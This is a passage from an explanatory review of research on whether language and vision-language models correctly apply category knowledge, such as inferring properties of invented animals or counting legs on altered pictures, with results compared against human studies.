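Kirkpatrick and Sterken also tested whether models distinguish a generic statement from one with "all". It doesn't follow with certainty from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" that Chuck is cute, because he could be an exception. On questions like this, the 28 models wrongly answered "yes" 75% of the time on average. They answered "yes" just as often when the first statement began with "all", which made "yes" the correct answer.

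The averages alone can't show whether the models treat "Cats are cute" as meaning "All cats are cute" or are biased toward one answer. Models that did well on one version tended to do badly on the other, as they would if some usually answered "yes" and others "no" whatever the wording.

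## Experiments with invented properties

Suppose someone tells a model that dogs are "daxable" and asks whether corgis are daxable too. The word is made up, so the answer can't have been in the model's training data. If the model answers yes, it must have inferred this from what it has learned about dogs and corgis. With real properties, it's harder to tell whether the model made an inference. A model that accepts "Corgis have livers" may have inferred it from a fact about dogs, or its training data may have included the statement, for example from a vet's website.

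Inferring that corgis have a property because dogs have it is property inheritance, as is concluding that Tweety flies because birds do. People probably know many latent properties this way, since hardly anyone has been told that corgis in particular have livers. A model may wrongly attribute the property to something outside the category, which is a false attribution, or fail to attribute it to a member.

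### Real properties, invented animals

An early set of tests used real properties and made-up animals instead. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) started from the Cambridge feature norms, with missing properties filled in by hand. The Cambridge volunteers had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals, for example. Misra and colleagues matched each concept that had a property with one that lacked it, which gave 49,280 pairs of sentences such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model was right if it gave "can fly" a higher probability after "A robin" than after "A penguin". They tested 22 models this way, the largest being GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters.

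Accuracy depended heavily on how similar the wrong concept was to the right one. For the property "has striped patterns", the right concept might be a zebra and the wrong one a horse, a deer or a giraffe, each similar to a zebra by a different measure, or a randomly chosen bat. Even the weakest model scored 71% when the wrong concept was random, but the best score was only 76% when it was similar. GPT-J ranked the right concept above all four wrong ones only 53% of the time, though guessing would do so about 6% of the time. The models had evidently learned which broad kinds of thing have a property, but they were much less reliable about which members of a kind have it.

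Misra and colleagues then introduced an invented animal, such as a "wug", to see whether it would inherit the properties of a real one. In the hardest versions they added a second invented animal, a "dax", as a distraction. The model then had to choose between "a wug can fly" and "a dax can fly". These are the average scores of the 22 models on pairs of animals, where guessing would score 50%:

| | Correct text before "can fly" | Accuracy |
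|---|---|---|
| Real animal | A robin | 67.1% |
| Invented animal | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug | 68.9% |
| Distraction first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug | 59.2% |
| Distraction in between | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug | 47.2% |

The models did no worse with a wug than with a robin. This isn't strong evidence of inheritance, because "robin" still appears shortly before "fly", and a simple association between the two words could produce the same result. The distraction removes that shortcut by putting both "robin" and "penguin" in each text. Averaging the last two rows cancels out any preference for the most recently named animal and gives 53%, barely above chance.

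Models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2 and GPT-J, did have such a preference, and it grew with size among the open models. When the distraction came in between, GPT-J scored 26 percentage points below chance, even on pairs where it had correctly preferred the robin to the penguin. On a smaller sample, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models scored about 91% without a distraction but still below chance with one in between.

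Guessing at random would score 50%, so these lower scores mean that the models tended to give the property to whichever animal came last. They failed to match the made-up names to the right animals, which doesn't suggest that they misclassified penguins as flying birds. Misra and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how well people would do, but some would surely mix up names like "wug" and "dax" too.

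Misra and colleagues also found that the models sometimes succeeded with a wug after failing with the real animal. When a model had given the higher probability to a false sentence, such as "A penguin can fly", it still chose correctly between the wugs 41% of the time. They think superficial cues led the models to these correct answers by luck. But in some of these cases, the sentence about the real animal may have been the worse measure of what the model knows, because reporting bias affects its probability.

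### Real categories, an invented property

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, used the "daxable" question itself. They took objects and categories from THINGS and made 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, such as toys and dolls. They then made another 2,016 pairs by replacing the member with something outside the category, for a total of 4,032. Half of these replacements were the ones most similar to the category, and half were the least similar.

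They put the pairs to four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: two versions of Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each question, they compared the probabilities of the two answers:

score for "yes" = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

A model was right about a member if this score was above 0.5, and about an outsider if it was below 0.5. Its sensitivity to categories is the share of all pairs it got right. The four models scored between 79% and 90%, while guessing would give 50%. They usually answered "no" when the question switched to a different property, such as whether robins "have feps" given that birds are daxable, so they weren't just saying yes whenever two nouns were related.

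The models' answers also depended on similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues measured similarity both from the contexts in which words appear in text and from people's answers to a triplet task. The scores for "yes" correlated with the text measure at 0.26 to 0.42 and with the human measure at 0.59 to 0.68.

These correlations exaggerate the role of similarity, because members tend to be more similar to their category than outsiders are. Consider a model that follows categories perfectly and ignores similarity. If members were on average as similar to the category as the similar half of the outsiders, this model's answers would still correlate with similarity at about 0.43. Comparing members with members and outsiders with outsiders is more informative. The models gave higher average scores to the more similar items in both groups, as in these answers from Gemma 2 9B to whether things are daxable,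 given that garden tools are:

| | Garden tool? | Similarity to garden tools | Score for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovels | Yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hoses | Yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Spears | No | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ham | No | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Gemma was more confident that hoses had the property than that spears did, even though spears are more similar to garden tools, so it was not relying on similarity alone. But similarity still raised its confidence for spears to just above the threshold, and Gemma wrongly judged that they had the property.

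Similarity could affect judgments about birds in the same way. On the human measure, a bee's similarity to birds is 0.92 and a penguin's is only 0.82. A model that relied on similarity alone would extend a bird's property to the bee more readily than to the penguin. If its cutoff fell between those two values, it would wrongly attribute the property to the bee and deny it to the penguin. Rodriguez and colleagues don't report the models' answers for these two animals.

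Their overall results do show that similar outsiders cause false attributions. They ran the test twice with the same members, choosing the outsiders first by the text measure and then by the human measure. Every model scored 4 to 7 percentage points lower with the second set, so things that people find similar were evidently harder for the models to reject. Because outsiders make up half of the pairs, the models' error rate on outsiders must have been about 8 to 14 points higher with that set.

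Withholding a property from an atypical member seems to have been the less common problem. The average score for the less similar members was usually still above 0.5, so low similarity tended to make a "yes" less confident without changing it to a "no". Some of that caution was reasonable, because the categories included breakfast, home decor and school supplies, whose members have little in common. Nobody knows whether being daxable is a property that all school supplies would share.

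Rodriguez and colleagues also reversed the questions, asking for example whether birds are daxable given that robins are. This inference is less certain, because a robin may have properties that other birds lack. But the models changed from "yes" to "no" on only 24% to 49% of the member pairs. In some of the remaining cases, they presumably generalized a fact about one member to the whole category. Rewording the prompt raised the smallest model's figure from 24% to 55%.

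### Finding the inference inside the model

The answers alone can't show whether a model represents category membership separately from similarity. To look for such a representation, Rodriguez and colleagues swapped parts of a model's internal state between questions, in four steps:

1. They gave the model a question about an outsider, such as whether orchids are daxable given that birds are, and another about a member, such as robins.
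2. They recorded the model's internal numbers for both questions at the same layer and the same word.
3. They copied part of the numbers from the robin question into the orchid question and left everything else unchanged. If that part carries the information that one thing is a kind of the other, the answer about orchids should change to "yes".
4. They used 3,000 questions to train a program to find which part to copy, then tested its choice on about 1,000 others.

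The "part" was a set of directions in the numbers, much like the direction from small animals to large ones that Xu, Zhang and colleagues found in Llama 3. Copying it at the first noun (birds) had little effect, but copying it at the end of the second noun (robins) worked much better, around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma. This makes sense because a model that reads from left to right can't relate robins to birds until it has read both words. At the best locations, copying produced the predicted answer in 80% to 90% of tests.

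A procedure that needs training might just learn to force the models to give an answer. To check this, the researchers also trained the procedure to produce two irrelevant words, "chart" and "view", in place of "yes" and "no". It never worked as well with these words, so the main result must partly reflect how the models handle the question.

The researchers then tried the swap on pairs where category and similarity conflict (dissimilar members and similar outsiders). Success fell from 80–85% to 63–67% with the human measure of similarity, but by only 3 to 5 percentage points with the text measure. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of category and similarity are "fundamentally entangled".

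The fall adds little to what the answers had already shown. If a model treats a spear as a garden tool, copying its numbers into another question will carry over a "yes", which counts as a failure. The conflicting pairs made up about a third of the test questions that used the human measure. If 60% to 75% of a model's ordinary mistakes fell on those pairs, depending on the model, it would get them wrong as often as the swaps did. The experiment is better evidence about where the model makes the inference than about how it represents categories.

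### Whether people do the same

Similarity also influences people's judgments. In a 1998 study that Rodriguez and colleagues took as their starting point, Steven Sloman found that people more readily extended a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, even though they agreed that penguins are birds. Sloman suggested that people may just judge how similar two things are, without consulting a stored hierarchy of categories.

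Some older experiments on memory also cast doubt on the family tree. If people store categories as a tree and move along its branches, they should take longer to confirm that a terrier is an animal than that it is a dog. This is hard to test with real categories because some links are more familiar than others. In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic avoided this problem by teaching people invented categories. The expected delay appeared in only one of their four experiments, in which people had memorised the links as pairs of category names. It did not appear in the other three, including one in which people learned the tree explicitly. The researchers concluded that people can reason through a hierarchy but avoid doing so whenever possible.

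People must sometimes infer a thing's properties from its category alone, though. Murphy and colleagues give the example of a friend who has bought a "muffelet", a new kind of dog. You would assume that it barks and has four legs, and you couldn't have compared its features with a dog's because you don't know any of them. Models are in the same position with Misra's wugs.

So a model that becomes less sure about a property as category members become less typical is behaving much as people do. We can't say the same about the false attributions, because Sloman didn't test items outside the category. People might also hesitate over whether bats are daxable if birds are. The spear error is clearly a mistake about categories, but until someone tests people on such items, we can't rule out that they make it too.

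### An invented family tree

Researchers can't control what a model has already read about the members of real categories. For *Latent Taxonomies* (October 2026), Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues therefore invented both the things and their properties, and added text about them to a model's training data.

The family tree had eight members with names like "bisder" and "ruper". It split into two main branches, each with two smaller branches of two members. The members had properties like "chubbles bragely". The closest relatives shared six properties, more distant ones four, and members of different main branches two. The training text stated these properties one at a time and never mentioned the branches, so a model could learn the tree only from the pattern of shared properties.

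One member, such as the bisder, also had a test property of its own, which its closest relative, the ruper, never had in the training text. The six members outside this pair each had a property of their own too. The researchers measured whether the bisder's property spread to the ruper more than the other six did:

advantage = log p(bisder's property | ruper) − average log p(other members' properties | ruper)

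If the model gave the bisder's property a probability of 0.02 after "ruper" and each of the others 0.01, the advantage would be log 2, or about 0.69. An advantage of 0 would mean that the family tree made no difference.

Sobotka and colleagues added the invented facts to the continued training of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The facts made up about 2% to 4% of the text for 5,000 training steps. The bisder's property spread to the ruper more than the properties of more distant members did. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, so it must have come from the family tree. A program also recovered the whole tree by grouping the members according to the internal numbers of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

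The effect was easy to undo. When the invented facts stopped appearing in the training text, both the facts and the tendency to generalise from them faded within a few hundred training steps. In two models with a billion parameters, a prompt that grouped the members differently also overrode the grouping from training if it repeated the new facts enough times.

Models with more prior ordinary training generalised more strongly, but larger models generalised less. Generalisation was strongest in the smallest Pythia model and the smaller of the two OLMo 2 models. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can quickly memorise each fact separately, whereas it is easier for a small one to learn what the members of a group have in common. They therefore predicted that larger models would memorise faster and generalise more slowly, and both predictions held in the Pythia family.

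That test supports the explanation but doesn't establish it. Larger models could memorise faster and generalise less for unrelated reasons, and the researchers didn't slow down memorisation to see whether generalisation improved. The models also differed in learning rate (how much a model changes at each step) as well as size, because each kept the rate from its original training. All were trained on the same amount of invented text, while companies normally train larger models on more data.

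The larger models also may not have been doing worse. The other six members formed three pairs of close relatives, and each had a property that its partner lacked. A careful reader could conclude that such properties belong to one member only, and that the ruper probably doesn't chubble bragely. The larger models may have picked up this pattern better. Real animals can differ in the same way, since horses have much in common with zebras but don't have their stripes.

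### How the wording limits the inference

The question about corgis began with "dogs are daxable", a generic statement, which allows exceptions. "All dogs are daxable" should make the inference to a corgi stronger, and "some dogs are daxable" should make it weaker. In 2002, Susan Gelman and colleagues found this order in adults and children aged four and over, who were most willing to extend a new property to a particular bear after hearing that "all bears" have it, less willing after "bears", and least willing after "some bears".

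In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) repeated the experiment in January with models that accept images, because the original had used pictures. They first gave ten open models preliminary tests like the children's. For each category, a model had to recognise the object in five photographs and deny that three other things were in each one. The models got all 20 questions right for between 15% and 66% of the categories, and made most of their mistakes on objects that looked similar to the one shown.

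A second test checked whether the models understood "all" and "some". Many failed, oddly denying that all the blocks on a table were red when told that there were 20 blocks and that 20 of them were red. Only two of the ten models, the versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were nearly perfect throughout, so the main experiment used only these two.

They chose 50 living and 50 non-living kinds that both models had recognised without error, and asked, for example, whether "this bear" has the T9 hormone if all bears do. They used ten invented properties and four ways of phrasing the question. Some versions included a photograph of a bear, and others used the phrase "my bear".

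Both models followed the human order, with or without a photograph. The average probability of "yes" was highest after "all bears", lower after "bears" and lowest after "some bears". After a generic statement, the models also extended the property less for non-living things than for living ones. Padmanabhan and colleagues connect this with the fact that people use generic statements mostly about animals. It might also be reasonable caution, since two bears are more alike in their biology than two lamps are in their construction. No one has run this version of the experiment with people.

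The models responded to more than the word "all". In the middle layers of the larger model, the internal numbers were similar for "every bear" and "all bears", for "certain bears" and "some bears", and for "a bear" and "bears". The researchers didn't alter these numbers to see whether the answers changed, so we don't know whether the model uses this grouping when it answers.

These results may be compatible with Kirkpatrick and Sterken's finding that 28 models answered "yes" about as often after a generic statement as after one with "all", because their study counted written answers and this one measured probabilities. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 after "all bears" and 0.80 after "bears" will normally write "yes" both times. The two Qwen models are also newer than the 28, and the researchers had selected them for understanding "all".

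Wording may also have affected the results of the experiment with garden tools, which used only generic statements. A model's answers about whether hoses are daxable may have been uncertain because generic statements allow exceptions, and "all garden tools are daxable" might have removed that uncertainty. People, however, don't always apply a statement about "all" members of a category to every kind of member. *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements* describes an experiment in which people accepted "All sofas have a backrest" but rejected "All handmade sofas have a backrest", although the second follows from the first.

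## Pictures of objects that lack their usual features

Property inheritance usually gives the right answer, but it fails when a model is shown a picture of a dog with five legs. Researchers have therefore altered pictures of familiar things to test whether models that accept images report what a picture shows or what is normal for that kind of thing. In the experiments with penguins, the exception was stated in words, but in these experiments the model has to notice it in the picture.

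### One leg too many

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to draw 91 well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each, producing 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They altered logos in much the same way, and used code to change flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns. People checked the pictures and threw out any that were unclear.

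The researchers tested five models from the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The questions didn't name the object or hint at an answer ("How many legs does this animal have?"). All five models answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. Their average results on the altered ones were very different:

| | What changed | Correct | Typical answer |
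|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | Number of stripes, circles or other elements | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9% | 89% |
| Chess and Chinese chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2% | 93% |
| Invented grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |

A seventh group consisted of optical illusions, half of them unaltered, on which the models scored 51%, about what guessing would give. Vo and colleagues' overall figures, 17% correct answers and 76% typical ones, are averages across all seven groups. For the five groups of familiar things, the models averaged 9% correct and 87% typical, so about 96% of their errors were the typical answer.

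Random miscounting of a five-legged dog's legs would have produced a mixture of threes, fours and sixes. But poor visual perception could still explain the results. Someone who glimpses a dog through frosted glass will also say it has four legs, and will nearly always be right. To show that a model is overapplying what it knows about dogs, researchers also need evidence that information about the fifth leg reached the model.

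### Whether the extra leg registers

When Vo and colleagues told the models to double-check their answers, the overall score rose by less than three percentage points. When the researchers put the normal and altered versions of an animal side by side and asked whether the numbers of legs differed, the models answered correctly only 12% of the time, far less often than if they had guessed.

Removing the background helped much more, raising the overall score from 17% to 38% and reducing typical answers from 76% to 35%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the model to give the typical answer. But other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, so correct answers replaced only about half of the lost typical answers.

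The most direct evidence comes from LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. Like most such models, it has one component that processes the image and another that produces the words. Vo and colleagues trained a simple program that used only the image component's output, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy. The full model answered "four" for over 99% of the five-legged animals. The image component's output therefore seems to have contained the information needed to tell the animals apart, but the full model didn't use it.

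There are two reasons for caution. An image generator had edited the pictures of five-legged animals, so the program may have learned to recognise traces of the editing instead of legs. The same model also scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, where guessing would score 50%, so it was bad at counting even when it had no reason to expect a particular number.

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) asked three open models the same question repeatedly. The chance of at least one correct answer was 15 to 22 percentage points higher with eight attempts than with one. The paper concludes that the models perceive the evidence but suppress it. But extra attempts also give a model more chances to be right by luck, so this is weaker evidence than the test on the image component.

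### Newer models and other objects

The newest models with published scores on altered pictures are from the summer of 2026. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and 14 open models on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. The alterations went beyond an extra leg and included a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels and a spider with four legs.

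The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures (96.9%) but only 47.5% on the altered ones, below the open models Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%). When the models got an altered picture wrong, they chose the typical number about 77% of the time. Each question had four options, so a model that picked a wrong option at random would have chosen the typical number a third of the time.

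The effect varied with the kind of object. Models gave the typical number for 73% of the altered insects and other crawling creatures, but for only 9% of the altered buildings. This would be expected if the models' knowledge of each kind of object caused the errors, because every insect has six legs but houses differ in how many chimneys they have. But insects also have more parts to count, which may explain some of the difference.

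Missing parts misled the models more often than added ones did. The models gave the typical number about two-thirds of the time when a part was missing and about a quarter to a third of the time when one was added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook. Assuming that an unseen part is there is also sensible in ordinary photographs, where one leg often hides another. In these pictures the edited area was fully visible, so that assumption led to the wrong answer.

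The researchers tried several ways to make the models rely less on what they knew. Warning them that some pictures were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average, as did blurring everything except the parts to be counted. The main tests had reasoning switched off, but switching it on for four open models added only 3.8 points. None of these changes brought the models close to their scores on normal pictures.

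In November 2026, *Believing Is Seeing* tested three later models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on pictures designed to violate common sense. It measured what affects whether a model's answers follow the picture or the model's expectations. Picture quality had a reliable effect in all three models. The strength of the expectation had a reliable effect only in GPT-6.1 Sol, and that result depended on how the researchers scored some of the replies. The researchers had to estimate the expectations from other, open models, which may have hidden part of the effect. Still, the result fits the frosted-glass explanation, that a model relies more on what is normal when it sees something less clearly, better than the earlier studies do.

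### Whether the fault lies in counting

Models also miscount when there is no typical answer to rely on. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the best of a group of models from late 2025 correctly answered 20.5% of questions about counting 3D blocks, while people answered all of them correctly. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), an October study of plain counting, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 20% and 75% depending on the condition, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 5% and 60%.

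One of Vo and colleagues' experiments shows that a model that gives the typical answer can also have trouble counting. They showed o4-mini a normal animal and a five-legged one, both correctly labelled, and then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of its answers giving the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%, because most of its answers were now other wrong numbers. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61% with the same help, but three-quarters of the test animals had five legs, so it could have done well by repeating the number from the example.

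Trouble with counting can't fully explain these errors. When Vo and colleagues tested GPT-5, it scored 85% on altered chessboards but only 5% on animals with an extra leg. Legs are thinner than chess pieces and overlap more, but a model that can keep track of the pieces on a board shouldn't find five legs so much harder. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 93% of counting questions correctly for normal pictures and 15% for altered ones. All but 0.4% of its remaining answers about altered pictures were the typical number.

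Models trained to mark each thing they count also did much better on the animals with extra legs. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters, scored 74% by listing the position of every leg, so the legs were clear enough for a small model to find. The larger models seem to answer without looking for the legs one by one, and prompting them to do so raised their accuracy only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

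In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more, so counting gets harder with larger numbers. But even with two parts to count, the models did much worse than on normal pictures. Because counting is easiest with small numbers, the errors there probably occurred mainly because the models expected the usual number of parts. Difficulty with counting adds to the errors as the numbers grow.

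### How people do

Expectation misleads people too, if they have only an instant to look. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. These were their results on the altered ones:

| Viewing time | Correct | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50% | 34% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70% | 18% |
| 1 second | 83% | 14% |
| 2 seconds | 94% | 5% |

When people saw the pictures only briefly, they made the same kind of mistake as the models, though far less often. Most of these mistakes disappeared when people had two seconds to look. People were tested only on animal legs, with 16 to 28 people at each viewing time, so the results don't show how they would do on the flags or game boards. Few people know how many stars are on every flag, and counting the lines on a Go board takes more than two seconds.

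*CounterCount* has a broader human baseline, in which the majority answer from 25 people per picture was right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Majority answers cancel out individual mistakes, so a typical person would probably score somewhat lower. The altered pictures were still clearly easy for people, and a warning that some were altered left the human score almost unchanged.

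### Colour, kind and number

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond counting to test whether models describe what they see. GPT-4.1 wrote descriptions of odd scenes, such as a black banana, and an image generator drew them. Five people then checked about 18,000 candidate pictures and kept 4,698. Each picture came with six multiple-choice questions, and its score was the lowest of the six, so a single mistake counted heavily. People scored 96%, and GPT-4.1, the best model, scored 60%. On normal pictures, GPT-4.1 scored 86%.

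The researchers also picked out questions whose correct answers go against expectation. The models' accuracy on three types of these questions was as follows, with guessing at 20%:

| | Kind of object | Colour | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 46% | 35% | 42% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 41% | 32% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 35% | 33% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 43% | 31% | 40% |
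| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (2025) | 48% | 46% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 11B (2024) | 35% | 27% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B (2024) | 32% | 29% | 52% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B (2024) | 19% | 30% | 38% |

The models were already old when the study came out. Judging from the percentages, it included only 63 questions about kind, 100 about colour and 48 about number, so small differences in the table mean little. Lin and colleagues describe questions about the kind of object as the hardest, but seven of the eight models did worse on colour. This may be surprising, since writers seldom mention an object's usual colour and so give a model less to be misled by. But these scores don't show how often the wrong answer was the usual colour, so they are weaker evidence of overapplied knowledge than the counting studies.

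Lin and colleagues also showed that tests with normal pictures reveal little about whether models use the pictures. When they replaced the pictures with random noise, the models still answered about 95% of common-sense questions about the normal scenes correctly on average.

Image generators may have a similar problem. For *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), researchers had Gemini produce pictures of objects with unusual properties. They could use 89% of the pictures with a changed colour but only 36% of those with a changed number of parts. Some of the rejected pictures were merely unclear, but Vo and colleagues also found that requests for an Audi with five rings often produced one with the usual four.

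### Collisions that break the rules

In all these tests, the right answer was visible in the picture. In *InPhyRe Discovers*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) instead tested whether models can learn from examples that objects behave in an unfamiliar way. They made computer-generated videos of blocks and balls colliding, sometimes in ways that broke the laws of physics. In one version, a moving object hits another of the same mass and keeps moving at the same speed. A model saw two or three example videos with questions and answers, then the first frame of a new video, and had to predict what would happen.

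GPT-4.1 Mini was right about these collisions 5% of the time, compared with 74% on the normal version of the test. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model must have consistently chosen a wrong answer, presumably the one that fits ordinary physics. Gemini 2 Flash scored 71%, but this fell to 11% when only red objects could pass through others, so that it had to apply one rule to red objects and another to the rest.

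Qwen2-VL, an open model, did better than some others, scoring above 90% in nearly all the altered versions. But it may not have learned the new rule from the example videos. When Sreekumar and Boddeti replaced those videos with frames from unrelated videos, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 87% of the combinations of model and scenario. The models mostly learned the rule from the written answers.

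It's also hard to attribute the errors to strong knowledge of physics, because the 13 open models often got normal collisions wrong. Without examples, they scored above 80% in only 6 of 39 tests. The study compares each model with its own score on normal collisions, so it doesn't show how quickly people would learn the new rules.

One of the scenarios broke no physical law. A large, light object hit a small, much heavier one and bounced off. Almost all the open models did considerably worse on this than on ordinary collisions, and Sreekumar and Boddeti conclude that models confuse size with mass. Large things usually are heavier, so the models could again be applying what is normally true to an exception. But the models were told only that the small object had more mass, and had to work out from the examples that the difference was large.
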